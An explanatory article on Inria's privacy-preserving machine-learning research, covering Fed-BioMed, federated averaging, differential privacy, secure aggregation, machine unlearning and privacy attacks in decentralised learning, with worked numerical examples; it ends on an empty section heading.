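# Inria's research on privacy-preserving and federated machine learning, including Fed-BioMed

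## The teams, federated learning and differential privacy

Inria is France's national research institute for digital science. Several of its teams study how to train machine-learning models on personal data, especially hospital records, without gathering the records in one place or exposing the people in them. The main software from this work is Fed-BioMed, an open-source system for training a model across hospitals. The teams also do mathematical research on privacy in networks that have no trusted central server. In addition, they attack trained models to measure how much the models reveal, a subject on which they work with CNIL, the French data protection authority.

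Federated learning and differential privacy underlie all of this research. In federated learning, several parties train one model together by exchanging model updates while keeping their own records. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of a computation's results. Researchers usually meet that limit by adding noise.

### The teams

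Epione is a computational medicine team at Inria's Université Côte d'Azur centre. Balelli, one of its researchers, explains that the name stands for "e-patient for e-medicine". Marco Lorenzi leads the team's work on Fed-BioMed. In *Project ANR 24 IAS2 0001*, Lorenzi describes a newer project, Fed-Ops, which aims to keep federated learning usable in hospitals over the long term. Neo, a team at the same centre, studies networks. Giovanni Neglia, a member of Neo, works on federated learning over the internet and on attacks against federated learning.

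Magnet, in Lille, is a joint team of Inria and CRIStAL, the University of Lille's computer science laboratory. It studies privacy, fairness and the sparing use of data, and its researchers look mostly for properties they can prove. One of its main subjects is decentralised learning, a form of federated learning in which participants exchange updates with their neighbours in a network instead of using a central server.

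Aurélien Bellet did much of his work on that subject at Magnet. He has since moved to PreMeDICaL in Montpellier but remains an associate member of the Lille team. PreMeDICaL is a joint unit of Inria and Inserm, the French health research institute. Julie Josse leads it, and its members include clinicians and machine-learning researchers, according to Inria's *Human-AI Interactions in Medical Contexts*, a proposal for an internship there. Bellet also collaborates with the university hospitals of Lille, Caen, Amiens and Rouen.

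Privatics is the team most directly concerned with privacy itself. Its Lyon members work at the engineering school INSA Lyon, where Boutet is an assistant professor. He coordinates iPoP, a national research project on the protection of personal data, and is the scientific coordinator of PANAME, a project on privacy audits in which CNIL takes part.

### Fed-Malin and declearn

Much of Inria's federated learning research came together in Fed-Malin, short for "Federated machine learning over the Internet". A sponsorship agreement that Inria, its foundation and the postal group La Poste signed in March 2021 funded the programme, which Bellet and Neglia co-led. ActuIA, a French trade publication, lists ten teams: Coati, Comete, Dyogene, Epione, Magnet, Maracas, Neo, Spirals, Tribe and Wide. Privatics and PreMeDICaL are not on the list; Bellet was then still at Magnet. Inria held the kick-off meeting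 in Paris on 28 November 2022, with more than 45 participants.

The programme covered privacy and fairness, energy use, models that adapt to each participant, and data that vary over time and place. Papers were still appearing in spring 2026. The programme's bibliography, Inria's *Publications*, lists four conference papers for that year. Two concern privacy guarantees, one in learning the structure of Bayesian networks and the other in decentralised learning. Earlier entries include work on attacks on federated learning and defences against them, and a paper on scheduling training for hours when electricity is cleaner. A separate national project on digital health, running from 2023 to 2027, overlaps with this work. Inria lists differential privacy, computation on encrypted data and the automated "forgetting" of records among the project's subjects.

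Declearn is Magnet's Python library for federated learning, intended both for people who want to run a federated training job and for researchers who want to swap in their own algorithm. It works with models from scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and it includes several standard training algorithms, all of which need a central server. The first stable public version dates from 6 February 2023, according to Andrey, in *Add release notes to the website docs*. According to the release notes in Declearn (2024), the library gained secure aggregation in May 2024 and tools for measuring and improving fairness between groups in July 2024. The notes also cover differentially private training and list Fed-BioMed as a package that depends on declearn. The code is free to reuse under the Apache 2.0 licence. Version 2.9.1 is available on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where a 2026 copyright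 notice suggests that Magnet still maintains the library.

### One round of federated averaging

Medical studies often need patients from several hospitals, because one hospital has too few or too narrow a mix. The hospitals usually copy all the records to one server and then lose control of them. Federated learning instead alternates between training locally at each hospital and combining the results, as Bellet describes in the University of Montpellier's *Toward Better Data Protection*. Federated averaging is the basic algorithm for this.

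Suppose that K nodes take part. A node is a participant that holds data and trains locally, such as a hospital. Node k has nₖ records, and n is the total over all nodes. A model is a list of numbers, its parameters, which the formula below writes as w. One round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current model w to the nodes.
2. Each node trains w on its own records for a fixed number of steps and obtains a local model wₖ.
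3. Each node sends wₖ, or equivalently the update wₖ − w, to the server.
4. The server averages the local models, giving each a weight in proportion to its node's number of records:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

The server then sends out w_new and the next round begins. Training usually takes many rounds, because a model trained for long on one hospital's patients becomes too specific to that hospital.

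Suppose two hospitals train a model with a single parameter, currently 0.50. Hospital A has 300 patients and hospital B has 100, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. After local training, A's value is 0.62 and B's is 0.30. The new model's value is 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.54. A plain average would have been 0.46, lowering the parameter instead of raising it. Weighting by number of patients makes each patient count equally, so a small hospital with unusual patients has little effect on the result.

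### What updates and finished models reveal

In this example, no patient record has left either hospital. But Bellet calls federated learning only part of the solution, "often not enough to guarantee data confidentiality". The numbers that do leave depend on the records, and it is sometimes possible to infer information about the records from them.

An update from a very simple model can reveal a patient's data. Suppose the model predicts a risk score as w₁ × age + w₂ × blood pressure + b, and a node takes one training step on one patient. The standard training rule changes each parameter in proportion to the prediction error times the input that the parameter multiplies, which is 1 for b. If the patient is 64 years old with a blood pressure of 150, and the error is −0.5, the three changes are in the ratio −32 to −75 to −0.5. Anyone who sees the update can divide the first two changes by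 the third to get 64 and 150, because the size of the training step cancels out.

When one training step uses many patients, the same division yields a mixture of their values, and several steps of local training obscure the individual values further. Reconstruction attacks, which try to recover training records from a model or its updates, are therefore harder but still possible, especially against large models, whose updates contain far more numbers than a patient record.

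The finished model can also leak information about its training data, even if nobody sees an update. Models tend to fit the records they trained on better than new ones. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record checks whether the model performs unusually well on it and, if it does, infers that the person was in the training data. If all the training data came from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. An extreme case is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which has to contain its training records because it predicts by looking up the most similar ones.

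The seriousness of these leaks depends on who the observer is. The server is by far the best placed, because it receives every node's update in every round. Another node sees only the averaged model, but it sees one in each round and knows its own contribution. With two hospitals, that is enough for B to work out exactly what A sent. B takes the new value, 0.54, subtracts its own 0.25 × 0.30, divides by 0.75 and gets 0.62. B needs to know how many patients A has, which partners in a medical study normally do. With fifty hospitals, B could recover only a weighted average of the other forty-nine values. A user of the finished model has the least information, either the final parameters or just the model's answers to queries. But there may be many users, and the hospitals may have no contract with them.

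Analyses of these risks commonly assume that the server and the nodes are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. This assumption is more reasonable for hospitals with a signed agreement than for strangers on the internet. Three of Magnet's projects, TRUMPET, FLUTE and REDEEM, also address the harder case of potentially malicious participants, according to an Inria job advertisement on ZipRecruiter (2026).

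### Differential privacy

Defenses designed for specific attacks may not stop new ones. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting what anyone could infer from a result, whatever method they use and whatever else they know.

The definition compares two runs of the same randomised computation M. One run uses a dataset D, and the other a dataset D′ that differs from D in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

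Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ can swap places, so the inequality limits changes in both directions. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means a stronger guarantee.

For ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. An insurer might raise a patient's premium if a published study has a certain result. If that result has a 10% chance without the patient's data, and δ is taken as zero for now, the patient's participation can raise the chance to at most 27% or lower it to no less than 3.7%. The same limit applies to guesses about membership. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a given patient is in the data can be at most 73% sure after seeing the result. At ε = 0.1, the maximum would be 52.5%. At ε = 10, it is above 99.99%, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although actual attacks may be much less successful than this maximum.

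The δ term allows a small chance of a larger leak than ε permits. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0. If δ were 1/n, where n is the number of people, this procedure would expose one person on average, so δ has to be far smaller than 1/n.

None of this hides facts about people in general. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, differential privacy does not prevent an insurer from applying the finding to a smoker who never took part.

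The simplest way to meet the definition is to add noise to a count. One patient changes the number of diabetics in a hospital by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 1, the reported number will typically be off by one or two, which hardly matters for a count of 420 but can make a count of 3 useless. The usual method for training a model privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which at each step limits every record's influence to a fixed maximum and then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum.

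Each step uses up some of the privacy budget. By simple addition, a hundred rounds at ε = 0.1 each use a total of 10. More careful accounting gives a lower total, often much lower, and developing such accounting methods is part of the research on differential privacy. A differentially private result keeps its guarantee through any later processing, so noise that protects the updates also protects the model that the server builds from them.

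Two privacy budgets are comparable only if both protect the same unit, such as a record or a patient. Many implementations protect single records. If a patient has five records in the data, a budget of 1 per record may amount to 5 for that patient. There is also no agreed value below which the budget, epsilon, counts as safe. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls*, a guide to federated learning, gives no fixed thresholds and notes that stronger privacy generally requires more noise, which may make the model worse.

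### Which protection covers which observer

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server learn the sum of the nodes' updates but no single update. Because the sum stays exact, the method doesn't reduce accuracy beyond small rounding errors, but it also doesn't hide anything the sum reveals. Differential privacy adds noise to limit what a result reveals, but whether it protects the data from the server depends on where the noise is added.

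| Observer | Secure aggregation alone | Noise that each node adds before sending | Noise that the server adds after averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The server | Sees the sum, no single update | Sees each update, with noise | Sees each update, without noise |
| Another node | Sees the exact averaged model | Sees a noisy averaged model | Sees a noisy averaged model |
| A user of the finished model | Sees the exact finished model | Sees a noisy finished model | Sees a noisy finished model |

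Secure aggregation therefore hides individual updates only from the server. In the two-hospital example, the server would not see A's 0.62, but B could still work it out by subtraction. The protection also fails if the server pools its information with every node but one, since together they can recover the remaining node's update by subtraction.

Adding noise at each node protects against all the observers in the table, which is why GovTech Singapore's reference design runs DP-SGD on the participant's side before any update leaves. This reduces accuracy, because each node has to add enough noise to protect its own update by itself. Much less noise is needed if the server adds it once, to the average, but then the nodes have to trust the server.

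The two methods also work together. Each node adds too little noise to protect its update alone, but secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates, which contains enough noise to protect them.

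## Fed-BioMed: training models across hospitals

Fed-BioMed's developers designed it for small groups of hospitals and researchers who already work together. *Fed-BioMed* (Cremonesi, Vesin and colleagues, 2023) describes version 4.1 and the needs that shaped its design. The hospitals' computers vary in power and may be offline between periods of training. Hospital staff also want to decide which data and code the system uses. Of the four other federated learning libraries Cremonesi and colleagues compared, only SubstraFL had built-in controls over the code.

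### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants a model that outlines the prostate on MRI scans, as doctors do when they plan radiotherapy. A data manager at each hospital first exports the scans from the hospital's systems, replaces the patients' names with codes and converts the files to a format all the hospitals have agreed on. Fed-BioMed helps only with the conversion, by reading some common layouts for images and tables.

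The data manager then registers the dataset through a web page or the command line. This adds a description of the dataset, with tags such as "prostate" and "MRI", to a database inside the hospital, without moving the scans.

Meanwhile the researcher writes a training plan, which is Python code that defines the model, loads the scans and trains on them. The code will run inside the hospital with access to the scans, so a malicious plan could hide patient data in the numbers it sends back. Fed-BioMed therefore has an optional approval mode, in which someone at the hospital must read and approve a plan before it can run. The node keeps a hash of the approved code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It recomputes the hash before every run and rejects code that doesn't match, so a researcher can't get a harmless plan approved and then substitute another.

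Research would become very slow if every small change needed new approval from every hospital, so researchers can change some settings without changing the approved code, and the node can override certain settings. Approval still depends on the reviewer spotting problems in the code, and Cremonesi and colleagues don't present it as a complete defence against malicious researchers.

When the researcher starts the experiment, every node receives the request, and the nodes that hold a dataset with the right tags take part. They train the model locally and return its parameters, which the researcher's component combines, for instance by federated averaging. The researcher can follow the model's progress, adjust settings between rounds and resume from a saved state.

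Debugging is harder than usual. A data scientist would normally look at the scans on which the model does worst, but here only the hospital may see them. Someone at the hospital has to look at them instead, often without knowing much about machine learning.

### The threat model and later releases

The 2023 threat model assumes that the server and the nodes are honest-but-curious and that the nodes don't collude, but that researchers may be malicious. These assumptions fit a network of hospitals that trust one another more than they trust an outside data scientist.

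Treating the server and the researcher so differently is a problem because the researcher's component does the averaging. Code approval does not stop whoever controls that component from studying the updates. Preventing this requires secure aggregation or differential privacy. In version 4.1, differential privacy worked only with models written in PyTorch, and secure aggregation was unfinished.

Version 4.1 could also run inside a virtual private network, which shut out external attackers. Messages had no further encryption inside that network, so an intruder might have been able to read them. A separate component passed all messages between the researcher and the nodes.

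Several of these things have since changed. Safety, a company that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities, hosts a copy of the release notes on its page *Fedbiomed*. According to that copy, version 4.4.0 added encrypted access to the node's web page. Version 5.2.0 reworked the communication layer and fixed a fault that made secure aggregation fail with four or more nodes. Version 5.3.0 added a faster secure aggregation protocol, and 5.4.0 added protection for messages between nodes. The nodes now connect directly to the researcher's component, judging by Fed-BioMed's installation instructions on PyPI.

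The newest version listed in pepy.tech's *fedbiomed* (2026) is 6.3.2, released on 18 May 2026. The site counts 9,736 total downloads from PyPI. This count is a poor measure of use in hospitals, since developers and automated tests also download packages.

### The prostate trial in Rouen, Orsay and Nice

Cremonesi and colleagues tested version 4.1 on the prostate task at three French cancer centres in the Unicancer network: the Centre Henri Becquerel in Rouen, the Institut Curie in Orsay and the Centre Antoine Lacassagne in Nice. The team gave each site a different public dataset instead of using scans from the hospitals' own patients. This made it easier to get ethical approval and allowed a comparison with training on the pooled data.

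Nice had 147 training scans, Orsay 25 and Rouen 21. If the server weighted sites by size, as federated averaging normally does, Nice accounted for 76% of the average. The sites trained for 40 rounds of 25 local updates each, with code approval mode on. Inria hosted the central server.

The final model reached a Dice score of 0.868. This score is twice the volume shared by the model's and the expert's outlines, divided by the sum of the two outlines' volumes, so 1 means perfect agreement. The team then compared federated with centralised training in a simulation that did not involve the hospitals' machines. They used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats training five times with a different fifth of the data held out each time.

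| Training | Mean Dice score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated federated | 0.854 | 0.028 |
| Centralised | 0.850 | 0.035 |

The difference between the two models is not statistically significant (p = 0.63), although a figure caption in the same paper describes it as significant but small. The caption covers the scores from all the folds combined, so it may refer to a different test. The gap is tiny either way, but the scores vary enough across the five folds that a real difference of one or two hundredths could go undetected.

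Each round took just over a minute. Communication and coordination took 39–56% of the running time, whereas some other studies found almost no overhead. Cremonesi and colleagues attribute the difference to their small datasets, which left little training to do in each round. A fixed delay in the software at the start of a round may also have contributed. The overhead hardly matters for a run of about 40 minutes.

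The trial shows that the software can train a model across real hospital networks, but because it used public data, it leaves open whether the software would work as well on the hospitals' own records. The public datasets came with expert outlines and in usable formats, whereas elsewhere the team found that exporting and converting clinical data caused much of the frustration and delay. The trial also didn't meaningfully test privacy, because the scans were already public.

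Another problem is that the team chose the training settings beforehand, in a simulation on the same data. Researchers who can't pool patients' records would have to search for good settings through the federation, which would take many more runs, or borrow settings from another dataset.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation covers the part of the threat model that code approval does not. One method uses random masks that cancel in the sum.

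Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add their numbers, which are 5, 8 and 3. Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 99: A and B choose 40, A and C choose 12, and B and C choose 25. In each pair, one hospital adds the secret to its own number and the other subtracts it from its own. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock with 100 hours.

- A sends 5 + 40 + 12 = 57.
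- B sends 8 − 40 + 25 = −7, which wraps around to 93.
- C sends 3 − 12 − 25 = −34, which wraps around to 66.

The server adds 57, 93 and 66 to get 216, which wraps around to 16, the correct sum. It can't learn anything about A's number from 57, because every value from 0 to 99 was equally likely. For a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its parameters by its number of records before masking them, and the server divides the sum by the total number of records.

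In Low Overhead Masking, one of the two protocols in Fed-BioMed, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret once, before training, through a standard key exchange. In every round they derive new masks from that secret and the round number, so they don't have to communicate again to choose masks.

Joye-Libert, the other protocol, encrypts each hospital's update with that hospital's own secret key. The server's key is the sum of the hospitals' keys, and a joint computation during setup produces it without revealing the individual keys. The server can decrypt only the total of the updates, after combining all the encrypted ones.

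*Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning* (Taiello, Cansiz and colleagues, 2024) compared the two protocols on four medical tasks: predicting heart disease from patient records, outlining brain structures on MRI, outlining the prostate on MRI, and predicting blood glucose an hour ahead in people with diabetes.

| | Joye-Libert | Low Overhead Masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main operation at the hospital | Modular exponentiation (slow) | Modular addition (fast) |
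| Work per hospital | Does not depend on the number of hospitals | Grows with the number of hospitals |
| Data sent per hospital and round | About 2 × 32 bits per parameter | About 32 bits per parameter |
| Running time in the tests | Slower on all four tasks | Faster on all four tasks |
| Loss of accuracy | At most 2% | At most 2% |

For the prostate model, with 7.4 million parameters, this comes to about 60 MB per hospital per round with Joye-Libert and 30 MB with Low Overhead Masking, which is no more than the unprotected parameters would take at the usual 32 bits each. Joye-Libert's advantage in the second row would matter with hundreds of participants, but a hospital study rarely has more than a few dozen.

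With Low Overhead Masking, protection took less than 1% of the total time when the hospitals trained on ordinary processors. For the prostate model, which trained on a graphics processor, it took around 40% of the total time but less than ten seconds. The share was large mainly because the graphics processor made training so quick.

The loss of accuracy probably comes from preparing the parameters, because the masks cancel exactly. Both protocols work on whole numbers, so each hospital has to cut off extreme values and round the rest.

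Neither protocol works well when a hospital drops out in the middle of a round. In the example, if C lost its connection, its masks would remain in the sum of A's and B's numbers and make the sum useless. Flower, a general-purpose federated learning library, has a protocol that can recover from a dropout but requires more communication. For a few hospitals with staff on hand during training, repeating the occasional round seems better than the extra communication.

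### When federated learning is not worth its cost

Even when encryption adds little overhead, hospitals still have to install the federated learning software, maintain it and keep it connected for many rounds. Members of the Epione team have asked whether a simpler kind of collaboration would work as well, and their results are a reason for caution about federated learning, their own field.

The alternative is a consensus method. Each hospital fully trains a model on its own data and shares it once, so there are no training rounds to coordinate. To analyse a new scan, a user runs all the models and combines their outputs.

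Innocenti, Antonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Collaborative Learning Methods Cost-Effectiveness for Prostate Segmentation*, compared the two approaches in a Fed-BioMed simulation. They divided 266 scans among four nodes by how the scans had been made, and kept 41 scans from two further sources for testing only. For federated learning they used federated averaging and FedProx, a variant that penalises local models for drifting too far from the shared one. They tried three ways of forming a consensus on each point of a scan. Majority voting counts every model equally, STAPLE gives more weight to models it estimates to be reliable, and uncertainty-based ensembling weights each model by its uncertainty on the scan.

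| Method | Average Dice score | Training time | Data exchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One node alone | 0.64–0.73 | 22–38 min | 30 MB |
| Federated averaging | 0.80 | 116 min | 9,600 MB |
| FedProx | 0.75 | 116 min | 9,600 MB |
| Majority voting | 0.80 | 38 min | 120 MB |
| STAPLE | 0.80 | 38 min | 120 MB |
| Uncertainty-based ensembling | 0.81 | 38 min | 120 MB |

Collaboration clearly helped, but federated averaging and voting were almost equally accurate. Voting needed a third of the training time and an eightieth of the data traffic. Consensus methods took longer to analyse a new scan, 0.9 to 16.3 seconds compared with 0.3, but the delay would rarely matter to a radiologist. They were also less sensitive to an unusual node. When Innocenti and colleagues removed the node whose scans looked most different, the Dice score changed by 1.7–2.7% for the consensus methods, 3.1% for federated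 averaging and 5.7% for FedProx.

Centralised training scored 0.86 here, well above federated averaging's 0.80, although the two had scored about the same in the hospital trial. The studies used largely the same public scans but tested the models differently. Innocenti and colleagues gave each of six test sets equal weight, including two from sources that no model had trained on. In the hospital trial, 37 of the 50 test scans came from the largest site. Whether federated training is as accurate as centralised training therefore seems to depend a good deal on how different the hospitals are and how much weight the test gives to each hospital's patients.

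The prostate comparison covered only four nodes and one organ, so it is a narrow basis for general advice. The team has since extended the comparison to seven medical datasets and three types of task, with 3 to 23 participants. Judging by the prostate results, federated learning is hard to justify when each hospital can train a passable model on its own data and the models' predictions are easy to combine. The case for it is probably stronger when most hospitals have too few patients to train such a model, since combining poor models by vote may still give poor predictions.

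Privacy may also count against consensus methods, although Innocenti and colleagues consider the two approaches similar in this respect. Consensus methods share parameters only once, but each hospital shares a finished model fitted to its patients alone, which is a good target for membership inference. Secure aggregation can't hide these models, because the vote needs each one separately.

### Removing a hospital that withdraws

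A hospital may leave a study after its data have already shaped the model. The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which may affect models trained on those data. The safest response is to retrain from the beginning without the hospital, but this can take a lot of computation. In *SIFU*, Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022) propose retraining from an earlier version of the model instead, going back only as far as necessary.

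During training, the server keeps a running estimate of how much each hospital's participation has changed the model. Suppose the limit on this influence is 3, and one hospital's total is 2.9 after round 20 and 3.1 after round 21. If that hospital withdraws, the server returns to the model from round 20, adds enough random noise to mask an influence of up to 3, and continues training with the other hospitals. The server needs to keep only one earlier model for each hospital. The hospitals do no extra training before a withdrawal, and they can calculate their own influence if secure aggregation hides their updates from the server.

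The guarantee has the same form as differential privacy, with parameters ε and δ that limit how much the noisy model's distribution can differ from that of a model trained without the hospital's data. With very little noise, the server has to go back to the start of training, and with too much, the model may never recover its accuracy.

Fraboni and colleagues tested SIFU on five standard image datasets, including handwritten digits and celebrity faces, with 100 participants holding 100 images each. SIFU offered the best combination of forgetting and accuracy on four of the five when given at most half of the original training time. None of the datasets was medical, and a federation of three hospitals would be harder because each hospital has far more influence than one participant in a hundred.

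The proof also doesn't fully cover the neural networks in these tests, so the evidence that SIFU forgets is mostly empirical for them. For such models, the theory multiplies past influence by a factor above 1 in every round, which would quickly make the estimate very large. Fraboni and colleagues set the factor to 1 in their experiments and justify this choice empirically. SIFU also removes a whole participant, so it doesn't directly address a single patient's request for erasure.

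### Deployments on patient data

The results so far come from research datasets, most of them public. Innocenti and colleagues used 36 scans from a private hospital collection, but only to test models in a simulation. Taiello and colleagues used glucose data from 202 participants in a clinical trial. Neither study involved a federation of hospitals training models on their own records.

Cremonesi and colleagues mention a first deployment in a collaborative clinical project, but they report results only from the prostate trial. Getting that far took several rounds of discussion with the hospitals' data protection officers. Typical requirements in real deployments include a minimum number of patients per site, secure aggregation, differential privacy and compliance with each hospital's firewall rules. The team rated version 4.1 at level 5 on the European Union's nine-level technology readiness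 scale, which means validation in a relevant environment, well short of routine use.

In Fed-Ops, a newer project, Lorenzi plans to use federated learning with Unicancer hospitals to study how cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. The project has no clinical results yet. The study would be a much harder test than outlining a prostate, because hospitals would have to agree on what counts as a response and record it in the same way.

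## Differential privacy without a trusted server

The hospitals in the prostate trial relied on a central server that Inria hosted. Larger or more loosely organized groups may have no server that every member trusts, in which case each member has to protect its data before sending anything. This protection reduces accuracy, and Inria researchers have spent several years making that loss smaller.

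### The cost of distrust

Suppose 10,000 people each hold a value between 0 and 1 and want to know the mean. If they all trust a server, they send it their values and it adds noise once, to the sum. One person can change the sum by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 5 is enough for a privacy budget of 1, with δ below one in 100,000. Dividing the noisy sum by 10,000 gives the mean with an error of 0.0005.

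Without a trusted server, each person has to add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to their own value, so someone who holds 0.4 might report 7.3. The 10,000 noise terms partly cancel in the sum, but their combined standard deviation is still 5 × √10,000 = 500. The error in the mean is therefore 0.05, a hundred times larger than with a trusted server. If the group wants to estimate a complication rate of 3%, an error of 5 percentage points makes the answer useless, while the error with a trusted server hardly matters.

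Researchers call the first arrangement central differential privacy and the second local differential privacy. *An Accurate, Scalable and Verifiable Protocol for Federated Differentially Private Averaging* (Sabater, Bellet and Ramon, 2020) points out that the gap between their errors grows with the square root of the number of people, and that no local method can do fundamentally better. Secure aggregation can close the gap, but in the standard protocol every pair of participants exchanges messages, which means about 50 million pairs for 10,000 people.

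### Noise that cancels

Sabater and colleagues designed a protocol, GOPA, in which each person deals with only a few dozen others:

1. Each person picks some partners at random. Each pair shares a random number that cancels in the sum, like the masks in Fed-BioMed's secure aggregation.
2. Each person also adds a little independent noise, which doesn't cancel.
3. Everyone publishes the result, and anyone can compute the average.

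In the example above, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per person is enough, because it adds up to 5 over 10,000 people. The error in the mean is back to 0.0005. Noise of 0.05 would barely blur a single value, so the cancelling noise has to hide the individuals. How large it must be depends on who exchanges noise with whom. For 10,000 people and a stricter budget of 0.1, these standard deviations suffice:

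| Who exchanges noise | Everyone honest and online | Half honest and online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every pair | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Random partners | 34.7 (20 picks each) | 28.4 (40 picks each) |
| Worst case, a single chain | 9,655 | 6,115 |

Large cancelling noise does not harm the average as long as both partners stay to the end. If one drops out, the other can reveal the number they shared so the group can subtract it. Noise that is not subtracted only makes the average less accurate, whereas a leftover mask would make it useless.

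GOPA also guards against cheating. Participants publish encrypted commitments to their numbers and prove that they did the arithmetic correctly without revealing the numbers. They can still lie about their own value, as they could with a trusted server.

In a test on housing data, 10,000 simulated users, each holding one or two records, trained a simple classifier with a total privacy budget of 1. Adding noise locally produced no useful model, but GOPA came close to the accuracy of a trusted server, even when its noise was set on the assumption that only half the users were honest and online.

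### Reconstructing data across a network

In decentralised learning, each node repeatedly averages its model with those of its neighbours, a process known as gossip. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) showed that distance in the network often doesn't protect privacy, even though a node receives models only from its neighbours and information from further away arrives already mixed with other nodes' data.

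An example with three nodes in a line shows why. A, B and C hold the values 6, 3 and 9, and B can communicate with both of the others. B first sends A its own value, 3. It then averages all three values and sends A the result, 6. A knows its own value and the averaging weights, so it can compute C's value, 3 × 6 − 6 − 3 = 9, without ever exchanging a message with C.

In a larger network, every message gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown private values, and with enough equations the attacker can solve for many of those values. The attacker is honest-but-curious and must know the network and its weights, which partners in a hospital consortium probably would. Since the equations' coefficients don't depend on the data, the organisers of a network can work out in advance which nodes the attack would expose.

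Training is harder to attack than averaging because each node computes a new gradient (the direction in which its data push the model) every round, which adds unknowns. El Mrini and colleagues therefore assume that a node's gradient stays roughly constant, estimate it by least squares, and pass the estimate to an existing reconstruction attack.

They tested the averaging attack on random networks and on Facebook friendship networks, one of which had 148 people. A single attacker could often recover the values of nodes well beyond its own neighbours. Attackers with more neighbours tended to reconstruct a larger share of nodes, with a rank correlation of 0.94 on both kinds of network.

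For training, they used a line of 31 nodes with the attacker at one end. When the nodes trained a simple classifier, the attacker recovered informative versions of small photographs from up to 28 steps away. When the nodes trained a small neural network, the attacker recovered handwritten digits from up to 26 steps away. On a historical network of 15 Florentine families, most nodes could recover a large share of the others' images. The success threshold there was lenient, allowing a typical pixel error of almost a third of the brightness range.

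Secure aggregation among neighbours would not prevent this, because it leaves the attacker in the position of a node with one neighbour, and the attacker at the end of the line already has only one.

These training attacks worked under favourable conditions. Each node held one record, the learning rate was very small, and the model in the photograph tests was already close to its final state. A hospital with thousands of scans would be a harder target. But plain gossip does not guarantee its safety, so the nodes need to add noise.

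### Privacy that depends on who is looking

Local differential privacy adds enough noise to protect against an attacker who sees every message in the network, but a single node sees far less. In *Muffliato*, Cyffers, Even and colleagues (2022) used this to define a separate privacy guarantee for each pair of nodes, called pairwise network differential privacy.

Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in the data of node u, and let O_v(D) be everything that node v sees when the algorithm runs on D. The guarantee for u against v is

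D_α(O_v(D) ‖ O_v(D′)) ≤ f(u, v)

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is convenient because privacy losses from successive rounds add up. A bound of f converts into an ordinary privacy budget of f + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). The definition lets f be smaller for a distant stranger than for a neighbour because a patient, for instance, may trust a family doctor more than the staff of a regional agency.

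Muffliato, named after a Harry Potter spell that fills eavesdroppers' ears with buzzing, meets this definition as follows:

1. Each node adds Gaussian noise to its value, once.
2. It sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values.
4. The nodes repeat steps 2 and 3 until they nearly agree.

To train a model, the nodes alternate between a local training step and a full run of Muffliato on the updated models.

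Averaging mixes the noise along with the data. For values between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, a message adds at most this much to the loss from u to v:

(α / 2σ²) × (weight of u's value in the message)² / (sum of all squared weights)

If node u sends its noisy value directly to node v, the fraction is 1 and v learns as much as under local differential privacy. If the message is an equal mix of 100 nodes' values, the fraction is 1/100. Values from distant nodes arrive mixed with many others, so the privacy loss falls with distance. On one of the Facebook networks, very little information leaked outside a person's circle of friends.

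The average privacy loss towards v, over all the other nodes, is n/T times smaller than under local differential privacy, where T is the number of messages v receives. If each of the 10,000 people has 10 neighbours and 20 rounds are enough, T is 200 and the average loss is 50 times smaller. The group could instead keep the average loss the same as under local differential privacy and reduce the noise from 5 to about 0.7, which would cut the error in the mean from 0.05 to 0.007.

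With this second choice, each person's direct neighbours would see that person's value with noise of only 0.7, so the neighbours would learn much more than before. Cyffers and colleagues acknowledge that the average is not a proper privacy guarantee. It is a useful summary only if people trust their neighbours more.

The shape of the network also matters a great deal. At a fixed average privacy loss, the squared error shrinks with the number of nodes n at these rates, leaving out constants and logarithms:

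| Arrangement | Squared error in proportion to |
| --- | --- |
| Local noise, all messages public | 1/n |
| Muffliato on a ring | 1/n |
| Muffliato with every node linked to every other | 1/n |
| Muffliato on a two-dimensional grid with joined edges | 1/n^1.5 |
| Muffliato on an expander | 1/n² |
| Trusted server | 1/n² |

An expander is a network in which each node has few links but can reach almost any other node in a few steps. A ring mixes information too slowly. A fully connected network mixes it immediately but lets every node observe every other directly, although a variant in which only one random pair communicates at a time avoids this problem.

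*Differentially Private Decentralized Learning with Random Walks* (Cyffers, Bellet and Upadhyay, 2024) replaces gossip with a single model that travels through the network. The node holding the model trains it on local data, adds noise and forwards it to a random neighbour. Compared with gossip, nearby nodes learn less about each other and distant nodes generally learn more, but on well-connected networks the random walk was more private at every distance.

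In a test with 2,048 users and an average privacy loss of 1, the walk reached 85–90% accuracy on four networks, compared with 66–77% for gossip. Part of this gain comes from the training method, because training progressed faster with many small noisy updates than with a few large ones. The main guarantee assumes that a node can't tell who sent it the model, which requires anonymous routing. Without anonymous routing, the privacy loss shifts by roughly one step in the network.

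### Correlated noise and tighter accounting

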